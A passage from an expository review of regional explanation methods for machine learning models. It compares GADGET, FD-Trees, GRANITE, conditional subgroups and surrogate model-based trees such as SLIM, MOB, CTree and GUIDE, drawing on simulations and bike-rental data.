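For the neural network, the single split near x3 = 0 gave an R² of 0.986 for x1 and a total R² of 0.99.

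The total R² is an average of the per-feature R² values, weighted by each feature's share of the initial risk. Features with large, varied effects therefore dominate both the total and the choice of split. For example, a model's slope for x1 might be 10 or −10 depending on the sign of x3, and its slope for x2 might be 1 or −1 depending on the sign of x4. The risk of x1 is then 100 times that of x2. If S contains x1 and x2, a split at x3 = 0 gives a total R² of 99%, but the R² of x2 is 0 and its regional curves are still flat. Splitting at x4 = 0 would correct them, but most stopping rules would reject that split because it would remove only the last 1% of the total risk.

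*From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), a plain-language account from MCML, the Munich research centre where several of GADGET's developers work, explains that regional plots "become reliable summaries" when local effects vary little within the final regions. In this example, the local effects of x1 vary little within the regions but those of x2 do not, and the total R² doesn't show this difference.

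The weights also depend on how each method measures an effect. mlr-org's *GADGET*, an R package that implements the algorithm, includes an example with 1,000 hours of bike data and three features: hour, temperature and type of day. With ALE, the first split separates working days from days off and removes 90% of the total risk. It removes 68% of the risk for hour, 17% for temperature and 100% for type of day. Type of day must therefore have accounted for at least about two thirds of the initial total risk.

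The type of day has such a large share because ALE measures its effect as a complete switch from one category to the other, but measures the effect of the hour across only one of ten intervals. A split on a two-category feature also always removes all of that feature's risk, because only one category remains on each side. Most of the 90% therefore comes from a feature that no longer has a curve.

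ICE curves instead give more weight to hour and temperature, which can have 20 grid points each, than to the type of day, which has only two. In the package's ICE example, which uses the same data, the split on type of day removes only 36% of the total risk, and two later splits on temperature remove 54%. Some of that 54% probably comes from the narrower range of temperatures in each region.

It seems better to keep the original score than to divide each feature's risk by its initial value before summing the risks. Dividing would make every feature count equally, so a feature with almost no interactions, whose curves differ only by noise, would influence the splits as much as the hour does. It also seems better to leave two-category features out of S unless their effects are of interest, and to report R² for every feature.

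### What a shared tree costs

*Interpretability-by-Design* objects that a shared tree applies every split to every feature. In its bike rental model, humidity interacts with nothing and needs only one curve. If humidity were in S, GADGET would produce separate humidity curves for working days and days off, only because the hour feature needs that split.

The number of regions can also grow quickly. Suppose a model has five unrelated interactions, and one border is enough to remove each. Five separate trees would have two regions each, ten in all, but a shared tree would need 32 regions to remove all five. With 1,000 observations, that leaves about 31 per region.

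Separate trees can also be redundant. An interaction between two features raises the risk of both, so their trees often split on each other's feature, although one of the splits would be enough to describe the model. *Interpretability-by-Design* therefore adds a step that discards trees that barely improve the fit. A shared tree works best when a few features, such as the type of day, change the effects of many others. If the interactions are unrelated, separate trees are probably easier to read.

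### Recalculating Shapley values after each split

With Shapley values, the analyst can either reuse the original values or recalculate them after each split. The definition in *GRANITE* would require recalculating them.

When S contains x1 and x3 in the running example, the split at x3 = 0 removes only half of the total risk if GADGET reuses the original Shapley values. The Shapley values of x1 then fall on a straight line in each region, so the risk of x1 is 0. But the Shapley value of x3 still includes half the interaction, 1.5·x1 or −1.5·x1. This term varies among observations with the same x3, and a border on x3 doesn't reduce that variation. With recalculated values, the split removes all the risk. Herbinger and colleagues therefore advise recalculating for each possible border during the search when a split feature is also in S.

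The choice also affects deeper splits, as their simulation with five features showed. The slope of x1 depended on the other four features as follows:

| Region | Slope of x1 |
|---|---|
| x3 at most 0, x4 at most 0 | 4 |
| x3 at most 0, x4 above 0 | 1 |
| x3 above 0, x5 above 0 | −5 |
| x3 above 0, x5 at most 0, x2 at most 0 | −3 |
| x3 above 0, x5 at most 0, x2 above 0 | −1 |

S contained only x1, and Z contained the other features. The next table gives the share of the 30 repetitions in which GADGET, after its first split on x3, split the lower part on x4 and the upper part on x5. Herbinger and colleagues specified in advance which features interact for the boosted trees, which they trained with XGBoost, but the random forest had to learn this from the data.

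| Local explanation | XGBoost, x4 and x5 | Random forest, x4 | Random forest, x5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE derivatives | 93% each | 80% | 90% |
| Centred ICE curves | 90% each | 63% | 73% |
| Shapley values, recalculated | 87% each | 73% | 90% |
| Shapley values, original | 10% each | 3% | 13% |

The stopping rule explains much of the gap. A new split had to remove at least a tenth as much risk as the split before it. If the model has learned the slopes exactly, we can calculate from them how much risk each split should remove. With ICE curves, the split on x3 removes 78% of the risk and the splits on x4 and x5 remove 9.8% each, above the required 7.8%. With the original Shapley values, the split on x3 removes 84% and the next two remove 7.3% each, just below the required 8.4%.

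The later splits lose more because x4 matters only when x3 is at most 0. Part of x4's influence is therefore a three-way interaction between x1, x3 and x4, and the Shapley value of x1 includes only a third of that interaction. Once GADGET recalculates the values among observations with x3 at most 0, only a two-way interaction between x1 and x4 remains, and the Shapley value of x1 includes half of it. The split on x4 then removes 10.5% of the initial risk and passes.

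The 10% in the table therefore depends on a threshold that the original Shapley values only narrowly miss. With a threshold of 0.08 times the previous reduction instead of 0.1, the second-level splits would have passed on the exact slopes even without recalculation. Whenever the search did make a second-level split with the original values, it correctly used x4 or x5.

Recalculation is slow because an exact Shapley value involves every subset of the features. If GADGET recalculates after each split, it has to compute new values for every observation at each level of the tree. It takes much longer if the split features are also in S. With ten features in both sets and 20 thresholds per feature, the first split alone has 200 candidates, each requiring new Shapley values on both sides. ICE curves need only one set of predictions for the whole tree. Herbinger and colleagues hope that faster approximations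 of Shapley values will reduce the computation time. The mlr-org package has built-in support for only PD and ALE.

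## Choosing regions in which explanation methods agree: FD-Trees and GRANITE

GADGET's regions depend on which local explanation the analyst chooses. FD-Trees and GRANITE compare explanation methods and search for regions where they agree.

Explanation methods can give very different results over a whole dataset. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on the hourly bike data and measured the importance of the type of day in three ways. Permutation importance ranked it second among ten features, Shapley values ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. None of these results was a mistake. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) call such differences the disagreement problem.

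### Why correct methods disagree

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) traces such differences to two choices in each method's design.

Explanation methods differ partly in how they credit interactions. Shapley values average the change in the prediction when a feature is revealed, over all orders of revealing the features, but a method can also use only the orders in which that feature comes first, or only those in which it comes last. The change is the feature's pure effect, which contains no interactions, when it comes first, and its full effect, which contains every interaction it takes part in, when it comes last. So a feature gets none, a third or all of a three-way interaction, depending on the method. PD curves show pure effects and centred ICE curves show full ones. Permutation importance,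 which measures how much the model's error grows when one feature's values are shuffled, also counts interactions in full.

The other choice is how to fill in features that are still unknown. Marginal methods draw values from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are, while conditional methods use only values that are plausible given the known ones.

A toy model from *GRANITE* involves both choices:

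f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

Here x1 follows a standard normal distribution, x2 and x3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x4 is x3 plus standard normal noise. We can calculate each feature's average squared effect from the formula.

| Feature | Pure, marginal | Shapley, marginal | Full, marginal | Pure, conditional | Full, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 2.25 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
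| x2 | 0 | 2.25 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| x3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.45 |
| x4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12.6 | 4 |

The features x1 and x2 are useless in the first column and the most important in the third. The importance of x3 ranges from 0.45 to 9, although x3 doesn't interact with any other feature. If we learn x3 first, we also learn what to expect of x4, so the conditional pure effect of x3 is 3·x3 instead of x3. If we learn x3 last, we already know most of it from x4.

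*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) explains that marginal and conditional methods serve different purposes. Marginal methods extrapolate when features are correlated, but they give insight into how the model works. Conditional importance measures how much performance drops without a feature when the others are still known, so two strongly correlated features can both score low.

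Splitting the data on x2 removes the disagreement about interactions. The model is then 3·x1 + x3 + 2·x4 on one side and −3·x1 + x3 + 2·x4 on the other, so x1 scores 9 and x2 scores 0 by every method. The columns still differ for x3 and x4. Splitting on x3 instead removes the disagreement about x3 and x4, but not the one about x1 and x2. With x3 constant, x4 varies independently of everything else and scores 4 in every column. After both splits, all five columns are identical in each of the four regions.

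In those regions, x2 and x3 score 0 even though the model uses both. The region borders now capture their influence, so a reader who looks only at the regional scores will miss it.

### FD-Trees: removing interactions

Laberge and colleagues' FD-Trees (functional decomposition trees) deal with the first source of disagreement. They use marginal methods only, and if the model has no interactions in a region, the pure effects, Shapley values and full effects there are identical. The tree therefore minimises a measure of how far the model is from a sum of separate effects. One such measure is the cost of exclusion, the error we make by leaving all interactions out:

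Cost = average of [f(x) − constant − sum of the main effects]²

In the running example, the slope of x1 is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of x3, and the cost is 3, the variance of the interaction. Another measure sums the squared distance between pure and full effects over the features. It equals 6 because it counts the interaction twice, once for x1 and once for x3.

Laberge and colleagues set three conditions for such measures. The measure must be zero if the model is additive over a box containing the region. If the features are independent, it must be a weighted sum of the interactions' variances. It must also not depend on the distribution of any feature that neither interacts nor correlates with the others. They proved that both measures meet these conditions, as does GADGET's risk for ICE curves, so GADGET with ICE curves is an FD-Tree.

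The measures differ in how heavily they penalise complicated interactions. With independent features, a three-way interaction has a weight of 1 in the cost of exclusion, 3 in the distance between pure and full effects, and 1/3 in the distance between pure effects and Shapley values.

Before growing the tree, the algorithm takes each pair of observations, puts one feature's value from the first into the second, and records the prediction. Repeating this for every feature takes 3.6 million predictions with 600 observations and ten features. The algorithm can then evaluate every possible split by averaging the stored predictions again. This is much faster than recalculating Shapley values as GADGET does, and the same tree works for both PD curves and Shapley values. The search is greedy and considers only the features that interact most.

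Laberge and colleagues first tried this on a model that returns x0 when x1 is at least 0 and x2 otherwise. On the exact formula, x1 has no importance by partial dependence, but by permutation it is as important as x0 and x2, and all three rank highest. The tree split at x1 = 0.02, and the methods then agreed closely on both sides of the split. In a second test, a neural network learned a rule that used one formula when x0 and x1 were both positive and another everywhere else. The tree needed three regions for these two formulas because each region is a box, and the area where the second formula applies does not fit in a single box without including part of the first.

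### Results on six real datasets

Laberge and colleagues trained random forests and boosted trees on each of six datasets with five random seeds, for a total of 60 models. For each model, they grew nine FD-Trees, one for each combination of three measures and three depths.

Disagreement can also fall simply because the explanations get smaller. If all explanations shrink to a tenth of their size, the squared distance between them shrinks to a hundredth. Explanations shrink in small regions, where predictions vary less, and even randomly grown trees reduced disagreement. Laberge and colleagues therefore compared FD-Trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees that group similar predictions. The ordinary trees produced the smallest explanations, but FD-Trees reduced disagreement more. This is the best evidence that removing interactions reduces disagreement by more than smaller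 regions alone would.

The choice of measure mattered less. Seven of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, and the distance between pure and full effects did best each time. That may be because this distance is the widest of the gaps between the three methods.

For a random forest that used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, every FD-Tree first separated married from unmarried people. Being old lowered the prediction among married people and raised it among unmarried people. Both effects are relative to the average of the person's own group, so they don't show that older unmarried people have higher predictions than older married people. For California house prices, a tree with four regions split only on latitude and longitude, and put Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose in separate regions.

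The method did less well on data from a Portuguese bank's telephone campaign. Even after three levels of splits, the PD curves were poor estimates of the Shapley values in some ranges of months. Laberge and colleagues suggest that it may be safer not to explain the model in those ranges. This is a sensible use of disagreement, since an analyst who looked at only one method would have no reason to withhold an explanation.

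### Regions where features are nearly independent

An FD-Tree would split the toy model on x2 and ignore the correlation between x3 and x4. *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that would address the correlation instead of splitting on x2. It looks for groups, called conditional subgroups, in which the feature of interest is nearly independent of the others. Shuffling the feature within such a group produces few impossible combinations of feature values.

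To find the groups for a feature, the method trains a decision tree to predict that feature from all the others. The tree uses neither the black box nor the outcome. The method then computes permutation importance and PD curves within each group. The average of the groups' importances, weighted by group size, estimates the feature's conditional importance.

An ordinary regression tree detects only changes in the feature's mean. Transformation trees, which *Transformation Forests* (2017) tests on simulated data, can also detect changes in its spread, because they model the whole distribution with a flexible curve and split where a statistical test finds that the curve's parameters differ.

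Molnar and colleagues simulated cases where they knew the true conditional importance. In one, the mean and spread of x1 jumped as x2 and x3 passed zero. With 3,000 observations and ten features, the mean squared error was 1.0 for transformation trees, 145 for a method that predicts x1 with a random forest and adds random noise, and 1,156 for ordinary permutation importance. Trees are well suited to such jumps, but they did worse when x1 depended smoothly on nine other features. Transformation trees then had an error of 901, against 141 for the random forest method. If the relationship is linear, x1 remains somewhat correlated with the other features in every group unless the groups shrink to single observations.

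Unnecessary groups add variance to the PD curves but do not bias them. If the feature was independent from the start, each group's curve has the same expected value as the global one, but a curve estimated from a quarter of the data has four times the variance.

The groups themselves can also be informative. In daily bike data, temperature was one of the two most important features for a random forest. The tree for temperature split the days by season and humidity. On humid summer days, temperature had no importance and its PD curve was flat, while in the other groups it helped predict rentals. But the splits were chosen only to group days with similar temperatures, so days on which the model responds differently to temperature can still share a group. Each feature also needs its own set of groups, as in REPID.

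### The GRANITE framework

*GRANITE*, presented at the machine learning conference AISTATS in 2026, combines these lines of work, and its authors include developers of REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees. It describes an explanation by three operators:

- The masking operator determines what replaces the unknown features: fixed baseline values, marginal draws or conditional draws.
- The behaviour operator determines what to measure: a single prediction, the variance of the predictions, or the model's error.
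- The interaction operator determines how much of each interaction a feature receives: none (pure), an equal share (partial) or all of it (full).

PD and permutation importance are then both marginal, but PD measures predictions and is pure, while permutation importance measures error and is full. In GRANITE, two explanations disagree if they differ because of masking or the interaction operator. A difference between a single prediction and a global importance score is not a disagreement, because the two describe different things.

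The analyst picks two explanations, and GRANITE looks for regions that minimise the distance between them:

Disagreement(R) = average over observations in R of Σ over features j of [explanation 1 of j − explanation 2 of j]²

Global scores have only one value per feature, so no averaging is needed. The search minimises the sum of this quantity over all regions. Taken literally, this formula gives a region of 20 observations as much weight as one of 900, while GADGET's risk weights every observation equally.

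Three theorems connect the objective with the causes of disagreement. If two explanations use the same masking and behaviour, their difference is a weighted sum of interactions. If the features are also independent, the squared gap between pure and full effects on predictions equals the gap between the corresponding variance-based importance scores. If only the masking differs, the difference between the explanations depends on how much more or less common each combination of values is than it would be if the features were independent, so it is zero in regions where the features are independent.

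"Interactions" has a wider meaning in the first theorem than elsewhere. When the behaviour is variance or error, two correlated features can interact because they carry the same information, even if the model only adds them up. A split may then remove redundancy rather than an interaction in the model.

### The search and its cost

GRANITE's algorithm resembles that of FD-Trees. For each feature, it stores a square table of predictions. Each prediction uses the feature's value from the row's observation and the values of all other features from the column's observation. The algorithm computes pure effects from the row averages and full effects from the column averages. It leaves out Shapley values to save time, but reducing the difference between pure and full effects also brings Shapley values closer to both.

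The tree tries up to 39 thresholds per feature and keeps at least 20 observations in each region. It stops splitting when it reaches the maximum depth, has too few observations to split further, or has almost no disagreement left. It then removes, from the bottom up, splits that reduce the disagreement by less than a fixed penalty for each extra region.

Pruning after growing the tree helps with a case that was difficult for REPID, in which the slope of x1 is 3 if x2 and x3 have the same sign and −3 otherwise. Unlike REPID, GRANITE also counts the disagreement about x2 and x3, so on the exact formula a split at x2 = 0 lowers the average disagreement per observation from 9 to 6. Splitting both halves at x3 = 0 lowers it to 0. GRANITE prunes based on this final result, so it keeps all the splits.

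The drawback is that the tables take up a lot of memory. With ten features, they hold 10 million predictions for 1,000 observations and would hold a billion for 10,000. Computing them took less than ten seconds for 1,000 observations and 30 features. GRANITE's experiments use samples of 1,000 to 2,000 observations to find the regions. The final explanations can then use more data, because each region needs only its own, smaller tables.

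### Are the older methods special cases?

*GRANITE* presents VINE, CohEx, REPID, GADGET and FD-Trees as special cases of its framework. This is convincing for REPID, because the distance between centred ICE curves and their regional average is a disagreement between full and pure effects, restricted to one feature.

CohEx doesn't fit so well. It compares each observation's Shapley values with a single average per feature for the whole cohort. *GRANITE* treats that average as a pure effect, but a pure effect varies with the feature's value. In the model f = 3·x1, Shapley values and pure effects are identical, so GRANITE's disagreement is zero everywhere and splitting cannot reduce it. If x1 ranges from −1 to 1, the Shapley values still range from −3 to 3. CohEx can reduce that spread by dividing the data along x1, although there is no interaction to remove.

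Transformation trees, which aim to make conditional and marginal full effects agree, are also a partial match. *GRANITE* acknowledges that the trees' regions make the pure effects agree only if the features become completely independent.

The classification shows which explanations a method compares but not how it finds or describes its regions. For example, it does not show that VINE's rules can overlap while GRANITE's definition requires separate regions. R-LOCO does not fit the classification because it removes a feature by training a new model, which none of the masking operators does. Fumagalli and colleagues note that their underlying framework also excludes counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to alter the outcome, and covers LIME only in part.

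### How much disagreement GRANITE removed

*GRANITE* reports results on the hourly bike data for three kinds of model. The algorithm learned the regions on training data, and the figures are the share of the original disagreement that remained on test data, averaged over five random seeds.

| Explanations compared | Model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and PD | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
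| | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Conditional and marginal permutation importance | Boosted trees | 26% | 6% | 3% |
| | Neural network | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| | Random forest | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Conditional and marginal PD | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

At most eight regions removed nearly all the disagreement between ICE and PD, and the figures were similar for three very different models, so the result is unlikely to be luck. However, the table has no random or ordinary trees for comparison. Laberge and colleagues had shown that even random splits reduce disagreement, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 100% to 4% comes from choosing the splits well.

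To estimate conditional importance, GRANITE trains a second decision tree that predicts each feature from the others, then draws replacement values from observations in the same leaf of that tree. If a region lies entirely inside one leaf, the conditional and marginal estimates are equal by construction, even if the features in the region are still correlated. The remaining 3% therefore reflects only the dependence that the second tree detected.

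Each row of the table also comes from its own search. GRANITE split the bike data by type of day and hour to reduce the gap between ICE and PD, and by hour and temperature to reduce the gap between conditional and marginal PD. ICE and PD curves can agree closely in a region even when both rely on impossible combinations of features. An analyst could minimise both gaps at once, but *GRANITE* warns that full agreement may then require many splits.

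### Leaving pairs of features intact

Removing every interaction can take many regions, especially if an effect changes gradually. GRANITE can instead leave two-way interactions alone and remove only those among three or more features. The example in the paper is a model with four independent features:

f = x1 + 0.7·x1·x2 when x3 is at least 0

f = −x1 + 0.7·x1·x4 otherwise

When pairwise interactions were allowed, GRANITE split 2,000 simulated observations once, at x3 = 0, leaving one product of two features in each region, which a reader can plot as a surface.

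On the bike data, this option split only on the type of day and showed the joint effect of hour and temperature in a plot. Temperature mattered most at commuting times on working days and in the afternoon on days off.

Allowing pairwise interactions within regions can reduce the number of regions but increase the number of plots to read. For a simulated robot arm with eight joint angles, removing all interactions led to eight regions and 64 curves. Allowing pairs reduced this to four regions, but eight features form 28 pairs, so a complete description would need 112 surfaces as well as 32 curves. Allowing pairs works best when only a few of them matter. In the robot arm, one surface showed that the interaction between two angles had opposite signs in two regions, which single-feature curves could not have shown directly.

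### From agreement to truth

Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that their whole method depends on the assumption that more agreement is better. Agreement justifies using one explanation where several might have conflicted, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is true of the world.

Suppose we fit a linear regression to the running example instead of a neural network. The best linear fit is f = x3, because the positive and negative slopes of x1 cancel out. This model has no interactions and its features are independent, so all the methods agree perfectly, without any splits, that x1 has no effect, even though it has one for every observation in the data.

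Checking the linear model's accuracy would catch this error, since the model accounts for only about 10% of the variance. *GRANITE* checks the accuracy of its boosted trees. Their typical error on the test data was 43 rentals an hour, compared with a standard deviation of 181 in the rentals, and the paper concludes that the explanations can show meaningful trends. That seems fair for the data as a whole. For regional explanations, it would be better to report the error in each region, because an error of 43 could be large early in the morning, when few people rent bikes.

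Accuracy can't show which of several redundant features matters. In the bike data, a working day is any weekday that isn't a holiday, so the weekday and holiday features determine the type of day. Permutation importance ranked the type of day second for the boosted trees because the model relies on it, but its conditional importance was zero because a model could predict just as well without it. GRANITE split on the type of day, and both scores became zero in every region.

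The original disagreement was a useful sign that another model could be equally accurate and use different features, but the regional scores no longer show it. Laberge and colleagues recommend showing importance scores from several methods side by side when explaining a model over the whole dataset. It makes sense to do this before splitting as well, because splitting can remove a disagreement that the analyst needs to see.

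## Fitting a simple model inside each region

The methods so far describe the black box with curves or scores. An analyst can also replace it with a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to reproduce its predictions. A single linear model is usually too simple for this. An ordinary decision tree predicts a constant in each leaf (final region), so it needs many leaves to approximate a sloping line. A model-based tree fits a small model, such as a linear regression, in each leaf. These small models contain no interactions, so the splits have to capture any interactions between features.

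Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, developed a tree of this kind, SLIM, at the bank Wells Fargo. For every possible split, SLIM fits one small model m to the black box's predictions on each side and adds up the errors:

Error = Σ left [f(xᵢ) − m_left(xᵢ)]² + Σ right [f(xᵢ) − m_right(xᵢ)]²

In the running example, the best linear model for all the data is x3, with an average squared error of 3. Splitting at x3 = 0 lowers the error to 0, because the linear models 3·x1 + x3 and −3·x1 + x3 then fit the two leaves exactly. Splitting at x1 = 0 lowers it only to 1.31, and splitting on x2 doesn't lower it at all.

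GADGET finds the same border with a different objective. REPID and GADGET look for regions where the local effects are alike, whatever the shape of their average, while SLIM looks for regions where the leaf model predicts well, which also depends on the shapes that model can fit. If the leaf models can fit any sum of curves and the features are independent, SLIM's error equals the cost of exclusion in FD-Trees. With simpler leaf models, the error also includes any curves they can't fit.

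A surrogate has to reproduce the whole prediction, so it must split to capture an interaction between x4 and x5, which REPID ignores when x1 is the feature of interest. But the surrogate needs only one prediction per observation, at the observation's real feature values, so it avoids the unrealistic combinations that ICE curves pass through.

### Curved effects and needless splits

The model f = x1², with x1 spread evenly between −1 and 1, has no interactions. The best single line is flat and has an average squared error of 0.089. Splitting at x1 = 0 removes 94% of this error, so a tree with linear leaves will make the split and fit a slope of −1 on one side and 1 on the other. A reader could easily mistake these for two groups that the model treats differently. The centred ICE curves are all identical, so GADGET's risk is 0 and no split can reduce it. The split is also unnecessary if the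 leaf models can fit curves.

Hu and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated observations. Seven features had curved effects, one had a linear effect, two were irrelevant, and there were no interactions. They fitted boosted trees, then ran SLIM with splines, which are flexible curves made of short pieces. After pruning, only one node remained, and it reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the boosted trees' predictions. Their pruning rule could remove splits below a node that already reached 99%, so it helped produce this result.

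Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, used a harder test with both curved effects and interactions:

f = x1 + 2·x2² + x3·log|x3| + x4·x5 + (x1·x4 if x6 = 0)

They fitted boosted trees to 2,000 observations, ran SLIM with four kinds of leaf model, and stopped splitting any node that reached an R² of 0.9. Loibl's 2023 master's thesis, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*, describes the same experiment. The table shows averages over repeated runs. Fidelity is the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the black box's, measured here on new data.

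| Leaf model | Leaves | Splits on features without interactions | Fidelity | Seconds per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19.8 | 61% | 0.902 | 56 |
| Quadratic, with a penalty on complexity | 3.6 | 39% | 0.915 | 35 |
| Splines | 1.9 | 0% | 0.930 | 11 |
| Smooth curves with automatic smoothing | 1.9 | 0% | 0.929 | 385 |

Most of the splits with linear leaves only approximated the curves of x2 and x3. Splines seem the best default here, although a reader has to look at plots instead of reading off coefficients. Some interaction remains even with two leaves, however. Interactions produce 18% of the variance according to the formula, and a single split at x4 = 0 leaves 7% unexplained, which is low enough to satisfy the stopping rule.

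### Four ways to choose a split

SLIM tries every candidate split, so with 100 features and 50 thresholds each, it compares 5,000 splits and fits 10,000 small models, two for each split. Hu and colleagues speed this up by dividing each feature's range into bins and storing, for each bin, the sums that a linear regression needs. SLIM can then fit the models for any split by adding up the stored sums.

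The older methods MOB, CTree and GUIDE first use a statistical test to choose the split feature, then look for a threshold. Their developers meant them to predict outcomes, but they also work on a black box's predictions. *The Power of Unbiased Recursive Partitioning* (2019) breaks the three tests down into interchangeable parts. For example, a test can use only the residuals (the leaf model's errors) or the full scores.

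Each observation has a score for each coefficient. In a linear regression, the score is, up to a constant, the residual times the feature's value, and it shows which way the coefficient would have to change to fit that observation better. MOB sorts the observations by a candidate feature and adds up their scores. If the same coefficient fits across the feature's whole range, the running total stays close to zero. MOB splits on the feature with the most statistically significant drift and tries every threshold to find the best one. CTree measures how strongly the scores correlate with each feature and uses a second test to choose the threshold.

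In the running example, the residual is 3·x1 when x3 is above 0 and −3·x1 otherwise. The scores for the coefficient of x1 are therefore negative below x3 = 0 and positive above it, so they drift clearly when we sort by x3. But the scores for the coefficient of x3 are 3·x1·|x3|, which drift just as clearly when we sort by x1. The tests therefore detect the interaction with either feature, but don't show which one would remove it in one split. By the exact formula, MOB's test gives nearly equal results for the two features. CTree's correlation is stronger for x1 (an R² of 0.75) than for x3 (0.42), so CTree would split on x1 and then need many more splits.

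GUIDE uses only the signs of the residuals. It groups each feature's values into categories and tests whether positive residuals are more common in some categories than in others. In the running example, this test would find nothing for x1 or x3 alone, because half the residuals are positive at every value of either feature. GUIDE also tests pairs of features, and would detect this pair because the signs of x1 and x3 together determine the sign of the residual. When a pair is numerical, GUIDE tries a split on each feature, fits the child models, and keeps the better split, so it would choose x3.

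### Why exhaustive search favours some features

Suppose that no feature is related to the outcome. Every threshold still reduces the error a little by chance, and an exhaustive search picks the one that reduces it most. A yes-or-no feature has only one threshold to try, while a feature with 1,000 different values has 999. Neighbouring thresholds produce nearly the same groups, so these aren't 999 independent chances, but the search still picks the feature with more thresholds more often, a tendency called selection bias.

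Loibl simulated 1,000 datasets of pure noise with four numerical features. SLIM clearly split more often on features with more distinct values, while MOB, CTree and GUIDE chose all four about equally often. When Loibl added one binary and two categorical features, MOB and CTree also chose unevenly, perhaps because a categorical feature has many coefficients in the leaf model, which fit chance patterns before the test can detect them. SLIM almost never split on the binary feature. It also split more often on a numerical feature with ten thresholds than on a categorical one with over a hundred possible divisions, so the number of possible splits isn't the only cause of its uneven choices.

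Loibl then simulated two equally strong interactions. In each, one feature had a linear effect whose slope differed between two groups defined by another feature. An unbiased method should use each interaction for its first split about half the time. SLIM chose the interaction whose groups came from a numerical feature considerably more often than one with binary or categorical groups. GUIDE always chose a binary grouping feature over one with six categories. CTree always split on the features with linear effects, which is less useful. Offering SLIM fewer thresholds reduced its bias in pure noise but caused unpredictable biases when there were real interactions, and Loibl advises against it.

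Selection bias may matter less for surrogates than for ordinary trees, because a black box's predictions contain no random noise of their own. In another of Loibl's simulations, with six irrelevant features, 7% of SLIM trees and 10% of GUIDE trees split on at least one of those features when fitted to the raw outcomes. None did when fitted to the predictions of a linear model with the correct terms. A black box that had fitted the noise would give less protection against such splits.

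### The four methods compared

Herbinger and colleagues compared the four methods, all with linear leaves, in three simulations. They repeated each simulation 100 times, with 1,000 training and 500 test observations. The trees had at most six levels and at least 50 observations per node.

- The smooth simulation was f = x1 + 4·x2 + 3·x2·x3, where the slope of x2 changes gradually with x3.
- The categorical simulation was the one that had caused problems for VINE, in which the slope of x2 is 8, 16, −8 or 0, depending on x1 and x3.
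- The mixed simulation combined gradual changes in slope with groups that two binary features defined.

The next table shows results for boosted trees that could learn only the true interactions. Each range runs from the smallest to the largest number of leaves.

| Method | Smooth: leaves | Smooth: fidelity | Categorical: leaves | Categorical: fidelity | Mixed: leaves | Mixed: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
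| SLIM | 14.3 (8–17) | 0.991 | 4 (always) | 0.987 | 14.8 (12–17) | 0.976 |
| GUIDE | 14.2 (8–17) | 0.991 | 4 (always) | 0.987 | 14.5 (12–17) | 0.976 |
| MOB | 12.9 (11–15) | 0.991 | 14.6 (13–16) | 0.977 | 14.9 (13–17) | 0.975 |
| CTree | 14.1 (11–17) | 0.990 | 13.5 (10–16) | 0.956 | 15.1 (13–17) | 0.974 |

The methods differ most clearly in the categorical simulation. SLIM and GUIDE always found four regions and never split on x2. MOB used x2 for 86% of its splitting and CTree for 98%, so both had more than three times as many leaves and still fitted worse. The running example showed the same weakness. An analyst reading CTree's tree would conclude that the model behaves differently at different values of x2, when the actual groups depend on x1 and x3.

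In the smooth simulation, the number of leaves reflects the stopping rule more than the model. SLIM and GUIDE split a node only if the split improved the fit by at least a set fraction of the previous split's improvement. If we keep halving the range of x3, each new split improves the fit by one eighth as much as the one before. A required fraction of 0.15 therefore stops the tree after one split, while 0.10 lets it grow until the nodes are too small to split. For a linear black box, SLIM had 2.1 leaves on average at 0.15, 12.1 at 0.10 and 15.7 at 0.05. Changing the significance levels that stop MOB and CTree affected the number of leaves far less.

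Herbinger and colleagues measured stability with the Rand index, the share of observation pairs that both trees place together or both place apart, and compared only trees with the same number of leaves. MOB and CTree produced more similar regions across datasets in the mixed simulation, and in the smooth simulation when the trees were small. SLIM and GUIDE trees varied more in size in the smooth simulation. Loibl found that some of these trees had almost half the observations in one leaf because splitting that leaf further had narrowly missed the threshold.

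Hu and colleagues claimed that trees are more stable when fitted to a black box's predictions than to raw outcomes. Loibl's simulations mostly confirmed this, with one exception. In the categorical simulation, SLIM always found four leaves when fitted to the raw outcomes, but found between 4 and 16 when fitted to the predictions of an additive model with smooth interaction terms. That black box had an R² of 0.97, but it had smoothed over the sharp borders between the groups, so a surrogate fitted to its predictions couldn't recover them.

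Herbinger and colleagues recommend SLIM and GUIDE for finding subgroups, and MOB and CTree for gradual interactions. The first recommendation has much stronger support. For gradual interactions, all four trees need so many leaves that they suggest also trying a model that shows pairs of features as surfaces. Herbinger and colleagues prefer MOB when the analyst can decide in advance which features belong in the leaf models and which may define regions.

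The GUIDE results come from Loibl's new R version, since the original source code isn't public. This version did not reproduce an experiment from the original GUIDE paper, so the original program may behave differently.

### Surrogates on real data

For the hourly bike data, Hu and colleagues fitted SLIM with spline leaves to boosted trees that predict the logarithm of rentals. SLIM split the data first by type of day, then split the working days at a temperature of about 16 degrees. GADGET had made the same two kinds of split for a random forest, so the result doesn't depend on a single objective or model. SLIM's three leaves reached a fidelity of 0.986 on new data.

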